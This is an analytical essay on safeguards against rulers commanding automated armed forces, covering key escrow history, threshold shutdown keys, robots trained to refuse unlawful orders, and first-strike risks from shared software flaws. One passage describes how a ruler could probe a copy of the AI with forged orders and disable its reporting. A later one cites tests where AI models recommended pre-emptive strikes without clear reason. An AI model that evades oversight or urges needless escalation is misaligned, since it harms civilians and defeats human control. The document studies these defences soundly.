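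On these figures, shared flaws would offer little hope to people living under the regime but would probably keep it from lasting for millennia. This assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. If repairs and better precautions reduced it by 2% each year, the chance that the regime would ever fall this way would be only about 14%.

It is unclear which assumption is closer to the truth. A regime can learn from each outage, and capable AI could find many flaws before they cause outages. But new software brings new flaws, and a regime that stopped changing its software would keep the old ones. Error correction would not remove them, because it preserves an AI system's mistakes along with its goals.

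## Building a weakness in on purpose

A democracy that buys an automated force could require the makers to include a way for courts, legislators or citizens to stop it. People would then not have to rely on someone finding a flaw in time. But governments have been building special access into phones and radios for decades, and intruders have repeatedly taken it over. This history is strong evidence against building in hidden flaws or any key that lets its holder command the machines, though it is weaker evidence against a publicly known power that can only stop them.

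### Three ways to weaken a force

A secret flaw is a mistake the maker leaves in the software on purpose. Anyone who finds it can use it, and an engineer who doesn't know it is deliberate may repair it. A secret access key works only for someone who holds it, but the public cannot check who that is. With an openly known shutdown power, the law sets out who may stop the machines and when. The design can also be public, and only the keys have to stay secret.

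It also matters what the access allows. If a court's key could give the robots any order, so could anyone who stole it. A cut-off on separate hardware could be built to accept valid stop orders and pass on no other commands, so someone who stole its keys could disable the force but not take control of it.

### The Clipper chip

Most of the evidence on deliberate weaknesses comes from disputes over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Denning and Smid (1994), in *Key Escrowing Today*, give the case for letting governments read encrypted messages. They write that court-approved wiretaps had helped prevent and solve serious crimes, including terrorism, organised crime and corruption, and that unbreakable encryption would let criminals evade such wiretaps. The police would still need legal authority for each wiretap, so the proposal did not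 depend on trusting every officer.

Smid managed the American government's attempt to put this into practice, announced in 1993. A tamper-resistant chip called Clipper would encrypt phone calls, and each chip had its own permanent key. The standards institute NIST and the Treasury each held one component of that key, which was useless without the other. At the start of a call, the chip sent the call's temporary key in a form that only the permanent key could unlock. Investigators authorized to wiretap the call could get both components, rebuild the permanent key and decrypt the call. The officers who held the components could not program chips or decrypt calls themselves.

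Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the strong encryption and lock the government out. The receiving chip checked the accompanying data with only a 16-bit checksum, so a computer could try fake data until some passed, which took about 65,000 attempts. Denning and Smid put this at 42 minutes, too long for a live phone call, and replied that later devices could lock after too many failures. A ruler might look for a similar way to make robots appear to accept stop orders while ignoring them.

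*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) argues that Clipper would have failed anyway, because it needed special hardware when software could encrypt almost for free, and because its growing database of keys would have attracted thieves. The cost matters less for robots, since a cut-off would add little to the price of an armed machine. A worse problem for a check on rulers is that both keyholders, NIST and the Treasury, belong to the executive branch, so one president could have pressured both.

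The government gave up on key escrow by the end of the 1990s. In 2010, investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 American wiretaps, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. The police had apparently overestimated the danger, though strong encryption has spread much further since.

### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

When American and British leaders renewed the demand for access, 15 computer scientists and security experts, Blaze among them, answered in *Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann et al., 2015). They accepted that the police should be able to carry out lawful surveillance. Their objection was that access for the police would make everyone's communications less secure, for three technical reasons:

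- Good software deletes each temporary key straight after use, so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. Guaranteed access would mean giving up such protections.
- Every new feature can interact with others and create flaws. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add this one, and testing would be harder because the police would use it in secret.
- The keys would be an extremely attractive target. Engineers normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but the police wanted access too quickly for that.

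Neumann et al. thought the hardest problem might be jurisdiction. If the United States and Britain could demand access, so could China, and somebody would have to decide which governments deserved it.

A future government could also misuse access that an earlier one had built with good intentions. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of American key escrow, quotes a 1996 warning that a bad government with the wrong technology could watch every move its opponents made, and might then be "the last government we ever elect". A tyrant could likewise inherit a central command key for an automated force, which is a good reason not to create one. A tyrant would gain much less from inheriting a stop key.

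### How intruders used access meant for others

In August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, unknown intruders installed hidden software in the switches that connected calls for Vodafone Greece. Ericsson, which made the switches, had included wiretapping functions in an upgrade the year before. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis) explains how the intruders turned these functions on and copied the calls of about 100 people to their own phones. The targets included the prime minister, his wife and several ministers.

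Vodafone's system could already tap calls, but the company had not yet bought the program that manages lawful wiretaps, which would have recorded each tap and let the company compare it with the warrants. The tapping went on until March 2005 and was discovered only because some text messages had failed to arrive. A regulator fined Vodafone €76 million, but nobody has established who the intruders were.

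Something similar happened on a far larger scale in Salt Typhoon, a Chinese spying campaign against phone companies. The hackers copied information that American police had requested under court orders, according to a joint statement by the FBI and CISA. According to Nextgov's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026), the hackers broke into several companies' wiretapping systems, which let them target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance. The FBI found that the campaign had targeted more than 80 countries. The hackers also stole ordinary call records, so only part of the damage came through the wiretapping systems.

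Intruders can even take over access that nobody admits to having built. Juniper Networks, an American company, sold equipment that encrypts traffic between offices. From 2008 its software used a random-number generator, designed by the US National Security Agency, that relied on two public values, P and Q. Anyone who knew the secret number linking P to Q could work out the generator's internal state from a little of its output, then predict everything that followed, including encryption keys. Juniper chose its own Q and has never explained how, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone knew the secret number for it.

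In 2012 somebody broke into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with another value. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what happened and showed on a real device that such a change lets an attacker decrypt traffic. Adding hidden access to a program that has none usually takes extensive changes, which someone may notice, but here changing a few numbers was enough. The output looked as random as before, so no test of it could have revealed the change, and Juniper shipped the altered software for more than three years.

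The clearest example of a secret flaw comes from TETRA, a radio standard that police forces use in most of the world outside the United States. In 2023 the Dutch security company Midnight Blue published an analysis of TEA1, one of TETRA's secret encryption methods. TEA1 officially has an 80-bit key, which allows about a million billion billion possibilities, but one step reduces the key to 32 bits. That leaves about four billion possibilities, which an ordinary laptop can try in minutes.

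Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the committee responsible for TETRA at the European standards body ETSI, told the journalist Kim Zetter that TEA1 had to be weak to meet export rules, but he would not call the weakness a backdoor. In Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, he also says ETSI kept the encryption methods secret because governments strongly recommended it. As a result, infrastructure operators and some police and military forces outside Europe relied on a cipher without knowing how strong it really was. Midnight Blue has no hard evidence that anyone exploited the weakness, but listening to radio traffic leaves no trace.

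TETRA also has a shutdown feature that users know about. Network operators can use it to disable a lost or stolen radio, temporarily or permanently. Because the operator controls it, the feature protects the radios' owner against theft but gives the public no protection against the owner.

### The dispute in late 2026

Four democracies were still arguing about access to encrypted messages at the end of 2026. In Britain, a tribunal ruled on 19 November that the government must confirm it had secretly ordered Apple to provide encrypted customer data, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Forced To Disclose Secret Apple Backdoor Order* (2026). Liberty, a campaign group that had to go to court to establish that the order existed, called the ruling "a victory for transparency", The Jerusalem Post reported in *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*.

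French deputies voted on 10 November to delete an article that would have banned the state from imposing backdoors on encryption providers. According to MacSouverain's *Chiffrement, deux démocraties, deux façons de le fragiliser* (2026), the interior minister denied that the vote authorised backdoors, and a joint committee of both chambers could still restore the ban.

Canada's Bill C-22, which was before a Senate committee by early November, would let the government require providers to build in surveillance capabilities. *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026) describes the government's position that providers could decline any requirement that would create a systemic vulnerability. A researcher at Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, replied that even since June, AI had increased the threat of attacks on such weaknesses. Geist (2026), in *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?*,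 notes that neither side believes in the government's compromise. The police say the bill would hardly change what they can obtain, while nearly two dozen technology companies and industry groups say it would put every user at risk.

The American proposal, the STOP CSAM Act, would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue online services that recklessly host or promote abuse material. It does not order anyone to weaken encryption, but *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* (Mullin, 2026) argues that it threatens everyone who uses encrypted messages, because companies might weaken encryption to avoid lawsuits. According to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), the bill was in a proposed amendment to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill but not in the House's version, and nobody had published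 the negotiated text by 5 December.

In all these disputes, the state wants access to its citizens' devices. A shutdown power would instead give citizens' representatives access to the state's devices, so each side might well adopt the other's arguments. A government that says keys for reading messages can be kept safe would find it awkward to argue that keys for stopping robots can't be kept safe.

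### Why stopping a weapon differs from reading a message

Some of the lessons apply directly. Keys for stopping a force could leak just as keys for messages can, and foreign spies would want them at least as badly. People might also use the access for other purposes. For example, if the court's stop orders travelled through the robots' main software, an intruder could try to use that channel to give other orders, much as the intruders in Athens activated dormant wiretapping functions for their own use.

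The complexity argument is weaker for an automated force. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have had to build access into their messaging software, but an automated force has one owner and perhaps a few suppliers. A cut-off that only checks a stop order and removes power from a weapon is also far simpler than a system that decrypts any conversation on request.

Misuse would be easier to notice as well. The taps in Athens went unnoticed for seven months and Juniper's altered software for over three years because spying doesn't disturb its victims. If 10,000 robots stopped, people would know within minutes. The owner could then change the keys and restart the force, whereas no one can undo the leak of a private conversation. But a thief could steal the keys quietly and save them for the night of a coup or an invasion, when a short stoppage would do the most harm.

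Courts approve thousands of wiretaps a year, while a justified halt might come once in decades. The keys could therefore stay in safes most of the time, which would make them harder to steal. But when somebody does need them, they may need them immediately. Clipper's managers hoped to provide access within two hours of a valid request. In that time, the bug in the earlier example, which leads to wrongful force in one encounter in a thousand, would cause about 1,200 attacks. Keyholders would also need regular drills, which would give thieves more chances to steal the keys.

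### A shutdown that needs three of five keyholders

One way to guard against both theft and cowardice is to have several keyholders and let a majority decide. Suppose a constitutional court, the legislature's majority, its opposition, an ombudsman and a citizens' assembly each hold a key, and any three can stop the force. Each would send a separate signed order, and the cut-off would remove power from the weapons once it had received three. The full authority to stop the force would never exist in one place, unlike in Clipper, where the key components were combined in one machine.

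If each keyholder acts with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least three act is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Suppose a criminal group or a foreign state wants to stop robots that are protecting people, and has a 20% chance of coercing each keyholder. With five keyholders, the formula gives about a 6% chance of a wrongful halt, compared with 20% with one. If each keyholder has a 70% chance of acting when a halt is justified, the chance that the robots are halted is about 84% with five keyholders, compared with 70% with one.

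These results hold only if the five keyholders act independently. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that they all do the same thing, perhaps because they owe their jobs to the same party or rely on the same bodyguards. The table shows how this changes the result for different thresholds.

| Keys needed | Wrongful halt, independent | Justified halt, independent | Wrongful halt, half in common | Justified halt, half in common |
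|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 26% | 97% | 23% | 83% |
| Three of five | 6% | 84% | 13% | 77% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 53% | 10% | 61% |

When three keys are needed, the chance of a wrongful halt more than doubles, and a justified halt becomes less likely. If the keyholders always acted alike, the chance would be 20% for a wrongful halt and 70% for a justified one, and five keyholders would work no better than one.

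More keyholders would not solve this. If 101 citizens held keys and acted independently, a majority would almost never be coerced and would almost always act when it should. But with the same 50% chance that they all do the same thing, the chance of a wrongful halt would still be 10%, and the chance of a justified halt only 85%. It matters more that the keyholders answer to different people, live in different places and can communicate without the government's network.

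A crisis could also change the probabilities, because a ruler planning a massacre would probably threaten or arrest keyholders beforehand. If that lowered each keyholder's chance of acting from 70% to 40%, the chance of a halt would fall from 84% to 32%.

A ruler is most likely to interfere when a halt is most needed, which is a reason to let two keyholders stop the force. But a 26% chance of a wrongful halt is high for people who depend on the robots for protection. A compromise would let two keyholders disarm the robots for an hour and require three to keep them disarmed. Restarting the robots should also need several approvals, since it puts armed machines back on the streets.

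### Divided command, expiring permission and lawful refusal

A government could use other safeguards instead of a shutdown power or alongside it. A comment on the Duck of Minerva post suggests that democracies could use cryptography to control which commands an automated force accepts, though the commenter expects that overseeing the programming of very powerful AI would be very difficult.

Command of 10,000 robots could be divided among five officials, each directing 2,000. If each official would obey an unlawful order with probability 0.5, independently, the ruler would get the whole force only about 3% of the time. But the ruler would get at least one part of it 97% of the time, and 2,000 armed robots are enough to clear a square full of unarmed people. Divided command is therefore better at keeping one person from controlling the entire force than at protecting a particular crowd. If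 one official obeyed, protecting the crowd would require the other four to be willing to send their robots against the fifth.

With expiring authorization, the robots stop unless enough people renew their permission. Suppose three of the five keyholders must sign each renewal. When a halt is justified, each keyholder has a 70% chance of opposing the ruler, a 20% chance of being too frightened or cut off to do anything, and a 10% chance of being loyal to the ruler. A shutdown that needs three stop orders would stop the force 84% of the time. Expiring authorization would stop it over 99% of the time, because keyholders who do nothing also withhold their signatures. If the ruler can force all of those who would do nothing to sign, the figure falls back to 84%.

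The drawback is that the robots would stop by accident more often. If each keyholder misses a renewal 5% of the time for innocent reasons, a daily renewal fails about once in two and a half years, and a monthly one about once in 70 years. But with monthly renewal, a ruler who loses the keyholders' support could still use the robots for up to a month. Adding a power to stop the robots immediately would remove much of that risk.

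A third safeguard is to train the robots' AI to refuse unlawful orders. This comes closest to replacing the soldier who will not shoot. It needs no keyholders, and a robot could refuse on the spot. Forethought recommends such training but admits that it is unclear how an AI should interpret the law when each side claims to be the legitimate government. In one of its scenarios, an army trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state without saying which comes first, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders. Some steps towards a coup may also be legal, so this training might not prevent them.

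Lawful refusal can also fail across the whole force at once, because copies of one model will probably all obey a given illegal order or all refuse it. A ruler could try different wordings, false evidence or a forged court order until one worked. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts worked would be 63%. The ruler could test these secretly on one copy of the model, then give the order that worked to the whole force. Forethought proposes having the AI report suspicious requests to outsiders, but this would help only if the ruler could not switch off reporting on the test copy.

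These safeguards fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine them. A forged court order might deceive the robots' AI, but the court would know it had not issued the order and could use its key. If a ruler had intimidated the court, robots that refuse unlawful orders might still disobey.

### A ruler who controls the factory

The main objection to these safeguards is that a ruler who controls the factory can leave them out. New robots could come without a cut-off, and a software update could remove the training to refuse. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power.

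Its reply is that removing safeguards has drawbacks. A leader cannot remove some safeguards alone, such as oversight by the legislature or terms that an AI company enforces technically. Others are harder to attack if they work efficiently and people understand the reasons for them. Some leaders might also never think seriously about seizing power unless they saw an easy opportunity. Even a powerful leader has a reason to want such safeguards, because a rival could seize power instead. These are reasons to expect removal to take longer, but the extra time helps a country only if somebody notices what is happening.

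How long it takes to remove the cut-off depends on its design. If a software update could disable it, removal would take minutes. If disconnecting it by hand were as quick as the repair in the earlier example, 100 technicians could alter all 10,000 robots within a week. But if the cut-off were part of the weapon's power supply and took ten hours per robot to replace, they would need 25 weeks.

Independent inspectors could use that time. Four weeks into the work, about 1,600 robots would lack a working cut-off, and inspectors who tested 60 robots at random would almost certainly find at least one of these. They should test with real stop orders from the real keyholders, because a ruler could copy the Juniper intruders and replace the keyholders' codes in the cut-off with new ones. The cut-off would then work in the ruler's own demonstration but not respond to the court. Inspectors would also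 have to examine the factory's records, because a second force built in secret would never appear in their sample.

If the keyholders stopped the force as soon as the inspectors raised the alarm, the ruler would be left with 1,600 working robots instead of 10,000. That might still be enough to hold the capital, so the country would also need human police or soldiers willing to enforce the court's decision. A ruler could bar the inspectors to try to avoid discovery, but the law could let the robots' permission expire after a missed inspection.

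## Shared flaws and the temptation to strike first

A flaw that lets dissidents stop a ruler's robots could also let a rival state disarm the country at the start of a war. If two rivals can each disarm the other this way, both have a reason to attack first, even if both would prefer peace. Running a force on several kinds of software makes such an attack much less tempting. Ordering the machines to keep fighting when they lose contact with headquarters also helps, but it puts civilians in more danger.

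The argument applies mainly to armies, because a rival that disabled only the police robots would still have to fight the army, unless the army's machines ran the same software.

### How fear of an attack can cause one

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may fear that the other is about to shoot in self-defence, so each has a reason to shoot first. Schelling thought that two nuclear powers could face the same problem.

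He argued that the danger depends on whether each side could still hit back after an attack. Two gunfighters in a Western can each kill the other, but the one who shoots first may survive. If both were sure to live long enough to return fire, neither would gain much by shooting first. An attack meant to remove an opponent's ability to respond is called a disarming first strike.

A homogeneous fleet of robots is a tempting target for a first strike. To disarm 10,000 tanks with bombs, an attacker has to find and hit most of them, but an exploit sent through a shared update server could stop 10,000 robots wherever they are.

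Robots might also make leaders more willing to start wars, even if the weapons worked perfectly. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, point out that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons reduces deaths on the attacker's side, which makes attacking less politically damaging. They expect this to make small conflicts between equally strong states more likely, and such conflicts can grow.

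### One line of software or three

Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of disabling any one line of software with an exploit. If the whole force runs a single line, the rival has a 30% chance of disarming all of it. If the force is split equally among three independent lines and the rival attacks all three, the force still loses 30% of its machines on average, but the chance of losing all of them falls to 0.3³, or 2.7%. The rival has a 66% chance of disabling at least one line, but it will almost always face a counterattack from the machines that still work.

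Schelling's model shows how this affects the decision to attack. Say that peace is worth 1 to each state and an ordinary war is worth 0. A state that disarms the other gains h, and its victim loses h. A surprise attack disarms its target with probability Q, and otherwise leads to an ordinary war, as does an attack by both sides at once. Let P be the chance that the other state attacks even when it would do better not to, perhaps through an accident or bad judgement. The expected values are

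waiting: (1 − P) − PQh

attacking: (1 − P)Qh

Waiting is better as long as

P < 1 − Qh

The table shows how high P must be for attacking to be worthwhile. The middle column assumes that each state thinks there is a 50% chance that the other has already fixed the flaw, which halves Q to 0.15.

| Value of disarming the rival (peace = 1) | One line | One line, with doubt about the exploit | Three independent lines |
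|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 85% | 97% |
| 2 | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| 3 | 10% | 55% | 92% |
| 4 | attacking always pays | 40% | 89% |

Schelling asked whether each side's fear would gradually increase the other's. In this model it does not, and fear has no effect until P passes the limit for one of the states, when both attack. If h is 3 and each state sees a 20% chance that the other will attack, two states with single-line forces go to war, while two states with three lines each stay at peace.

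Doubt makes an attack less tempting even if only one state has it. If h is 3 and one state doubts its exploit, that state's limit rises from 10% to 38%. It does not reach 55% because the state still fears the other's exploit. The confident state's limit also rises, to 18%, because it has less to fear.

These results depend heavily on h, which nobody can measure. In Schelling's own example, h is 0.5, so even a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace. A state with a single line would then attack only if it thought the other was at least 85% likely to attack. Shared flaws are therefore most dangerous when two states badly want something from each other, or when one sees victory as its only way to survive.

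Three lines also protect the force less than the table suggests, because separately written programs often share mistakes. If a tenth of each line's risk came from a component common to all three, the chance of losing the whole force would be about 5%. If the force needed two working lines to mount a serious counterattack, the rival would have a 22% chance of preventing one.

### Whether a patch would come in time

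In an online discussion of drone armies, a commenter who works on embedded systems expected drones to lose entire battles to software bugs. The commenter thought an army could accept this, because engineers would patch the bug and the next drones would learn from the failure. Another commenter replied that this assumes the army hasn't already lost the war. An army can plan for 10% of its drones to fail on average, but not for suddenly losing every important position to the same bug.

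The reply is persuasive for a force with a single line. Recovery from CrowdStrike's faulty update took about ten days, even with no enemy advancing. The first commenter has a better case if the force has three lines, because the surviving machines might hold the front while engineers repaired the others.

### Why a secret exploit is dangerous in a crisis

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that cyber weapons are good for winning a war but bad for deterring one. A government can display its missiles without making them much less deadly, but if it proves that it has an exploit, its opponent can fix the flaw. Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, took years to develop, but software makers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

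They apply this to the systems that leaders use to command nuclear weapons. Suppose one state has secretly disabled another's robots instead. What happens in a crisis depends on what the victim knows:

- If the victim notices nothing, it keeps making threats with a force that no longer works. The attacker knows it is stronger but cannot say so without losing its advantage. Both may refuse to back down, which Gartzke and Lindsay consider the most insidious danger.
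- If the victim finds the intrusion but cannot remove it in time, it may offer a compromise. It may also attack with whatever still works.
- If the victim finds and removes the intrusion, the two sides are as strong as before. But the victim now has evidence of the other's hostile plans, which could make the crisis worse.

An exploit also creates pressure to act soon, because it may stop working at any time and may work only once. Gartzke and Lindsay describe Canopy Wing, an alleged American Cold War programme to block Soviet military communications just before an attack. They reason that the Soviet Union would eventually have restored its communications and prepared to launch, so the United States would have had only one opportunity.

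Preparing such an attack looks much like spying. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* notes that an attacker would almost certainly have to penetrate the other side's missile systems in advance. States also break into each other's networks to learn about attacks aimed at them. Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that a state that discovers such an intrusion is unlikely to see it as defensive, even if it is. An engineer who finds foreign code on the server that updates the army's robots may be unable to tell whether the intruder planned to disable the robots or only to find out how many there are.

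James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, describes two other ways a crisis could escalate by mistake. Malicious software could spread by accident from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones, or a state could blame its opponent for a third party's attack. For example, if dissident hackers stopped their government's robots during a border dispute, the government might think an invasion had begun.

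### What players did with an exploit

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested some of these ideas in a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. (This Schneider is Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, not Fred Schneider of Cornell.) Each team led one of two equally strong nuclear states in a dispute over territory. Some teams had an exploit that could cut off the other state's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Some learned that the other state had such an exploit against them, some were in both situations, and some were in neither.

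No team used nuclear weapons in the milder of two scenarios. In the other, the rival had invaded and was considering a nuclear attack. Of the teams with an exploit and no vulnerability, 82% used the exploit and 21% used nuclear weapons. Of the teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability, 92% used the exploit and 11% used nuclear weapons. No team without an exploit used nuclear weapons. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

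The results support the idea that confidence in an exploit encourages attack. They fit less well with the idea that vulnerable states will strike out of fear, because players who knew only that their own weapons might fail mostly became more cautious. Schneider and colleagues had told players that the exploit would probably work, which may explain some of their confidence. But they described the vulnerability in nearly the same words, and players tended to take it less seriously.

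The game is weaker evidence about robots because many players regarded nuclear weapons as a last resort, and leaders might feel no such reluctance about sending machines across a border. The players also had no live opponent and nothing at stake.

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, reports that most research on real cyber operations has found little sign that they make crises more violent. She argues the danger depends on how a state builds its networks. A network with a few central hubs is efficient and easy to control, but an attacker who expects to disable the whole network through one hub has more reason to strike deliberately. An automated force run from one command centre would have this weakness.

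### Making a first strike less tempting

The most direct remedy is to use varied systems. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* explains that an attacker then needs a separate exploit and means of access for each type of weapon, which takes time and money and makes the attacker less sure of success. But different weapons may still share computer chips or a satellite navigation system.

Varied systems would also protect a dictator from dissidents, which is the clearest conflict between peace abroad and a check at home.

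A state can also keep part of its force in reserve, switched off and disconnected. Schelling judged a missile force by how many missiles would survive the other side's first strike. If a country kept 2,000 of its 10,000 robots in reserve, an exploit sent over the network could not reach them there. They would need either different software or a way to work without the network. Otherwise, the same exploit might stop them as soon as they connected. A flaw triggered by a date could also affect them once someone switched them on.

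Human soldiers would make a better reserve in one respect, because no exploit can stop them all. Keeping them would also preserve some of the old check on the ruler.

People can also slow down a crisis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) warns that automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information could combine to cause escalation, and recommends leaving time to verify what has happened before anyone takes an irreversible step. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that opposing autonomous weapons could escalate a fight before people could intervene. It also describes 2024 tests in which AI models given military planning scenarios tended to recommend pre-emptive strikes, often without a clear reason. Newer models may behave differently, but a government would need to test this before letting one decide when to attack.

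Faster alarms may not help. Schelling showed that when one side makes its warning system more sensitive, it misses fewer real attacks but has more false alarms. The other side then has more reason to fear a mistaken attack, so it makes its own system more sensitive, and both end up less safe.

The main objection to human control is that there may be no time for it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons could destroy command centres and even nuclear weapons especially quickly. Leaders can safely wait only if enough of their force would survive an attack, so human control works best alongside varied systems and reserves.

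Schelling's model also implies, more strangely, that a state can become safer by making its rival harder to surprise. He compares the two to business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it. A government that found a serious flaw in its rival's robots might therefore be better off reporting it. But few governments would give up that advantage, and fixing the flaw would also stop the rival's dissidents from exploiting it.

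### Machines that fight on when cut off

A state that fears losing its command centre can program its machines to act without one. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) makes the case for doing this with nuclear weapons. New missiles leave less time to respond, so a first strike might destroy a country's command system before anyone could order retaliation. An automated system such as the Soviet Union's Dead Hand would make retaliation more certain and so help deter the attack.

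Some vulnerable teams in the war game reached the same conclusion. One planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful cyberattack on its command system, and to tell the other state about this plan. Announcing the plan makes sense because it can deter an attack only if the other state knows about it.

Such orders help both a robot army and a ruler's robots at home against jamming, but not against an exploit that crashes the machines. Machines that have lost contact also fight less well together. The critic in the online discussion gave the example of two allied armies that each watch one of two roads. While they can talk, they always find the enemy and join forces. If the enemy cuts the link at the right moment, one army has to guess where to go, and the enemy wins half the time.

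Robots that act alone when they lose their connection endanger civilians because a lost connection rarely means war. Suppose a serious network failure happens by accident once a year and a foreign attack once in 50 years. If the robots start acting alone whenever the network fails, there will be no enemy about 98% of the time. They will still have orders to fight invaders, and nobody to correct them if they mistake a convoy of refugees for an invading force. In a real attack, civilians would be fleeing along the same roads that the robots were defending.

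A government could limit what cut-off robots may do. It might allow them to hold positions at the border and return fire, but forbid them to enter towns or choose new targets. Such limits would make an accidental massacre less likely. They would also make the force easier to defeat, and an army that expected to lose would be under pressure to relax them.

### When mutual vulnerability deters

Vulnerability can also help keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that it already deters states from trying to dominate the world with AI. If one state came close to building an AI powerful enough for this, rivals could secretly disrupt its training or, in the extreme, attack its data centres. Each state expects this response, so none should dare to try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

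They think it could be stable if states communicated clearly how they would escalate, built data centres far from cities and let others see what happened inside them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each side must be sufficiently able to see and sabotage the other's work. By the same reasoning, two rulers who could each stop the other's robots might both avoid provoking a war.

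But sabotaging an AI project differs from disarming a force in the field. A state that loses a training run can still retaliate with its army and missiles, while one whose robots have stopped may have little left to retaliate with. Sabotage can also be gradual, since training a large model takes months, but a first strike has to work before the other side recovers. A threat to bomb a data centre remains believable after everyone has heard it, whereas a detailed threat to use an exploit helps the victim fix the flaw.

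Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that a state may act early if it fears a rival's growing power. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A state with an exploit could be similarly tempted if it learned that its rival was about to add a second line of software. The second line would eventually make both states safer, but the months before its introduction could be especially dangerous.

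Mutual vulnerability is more likely to deter if both states have other forces that an exploit cannot reach, such as nuclear missiles or a large human army. An attacker would then gain much less by disarming the other side's robots (a smaller h in the model). If robots are the only force on each side, the vulnerability gives both states a reason to strike first.

Schelling points out that measures against surprise attack aim first to protect weapons, because weapons that can survive an attack discourage it. People living under a tyrant instead need to be able to stop the ruler's weapons. A local cut-off switch on each robot would reduce this conflict, because a large crowd could use the switches but a foreign state could not use them to stop the whole force from abroad.
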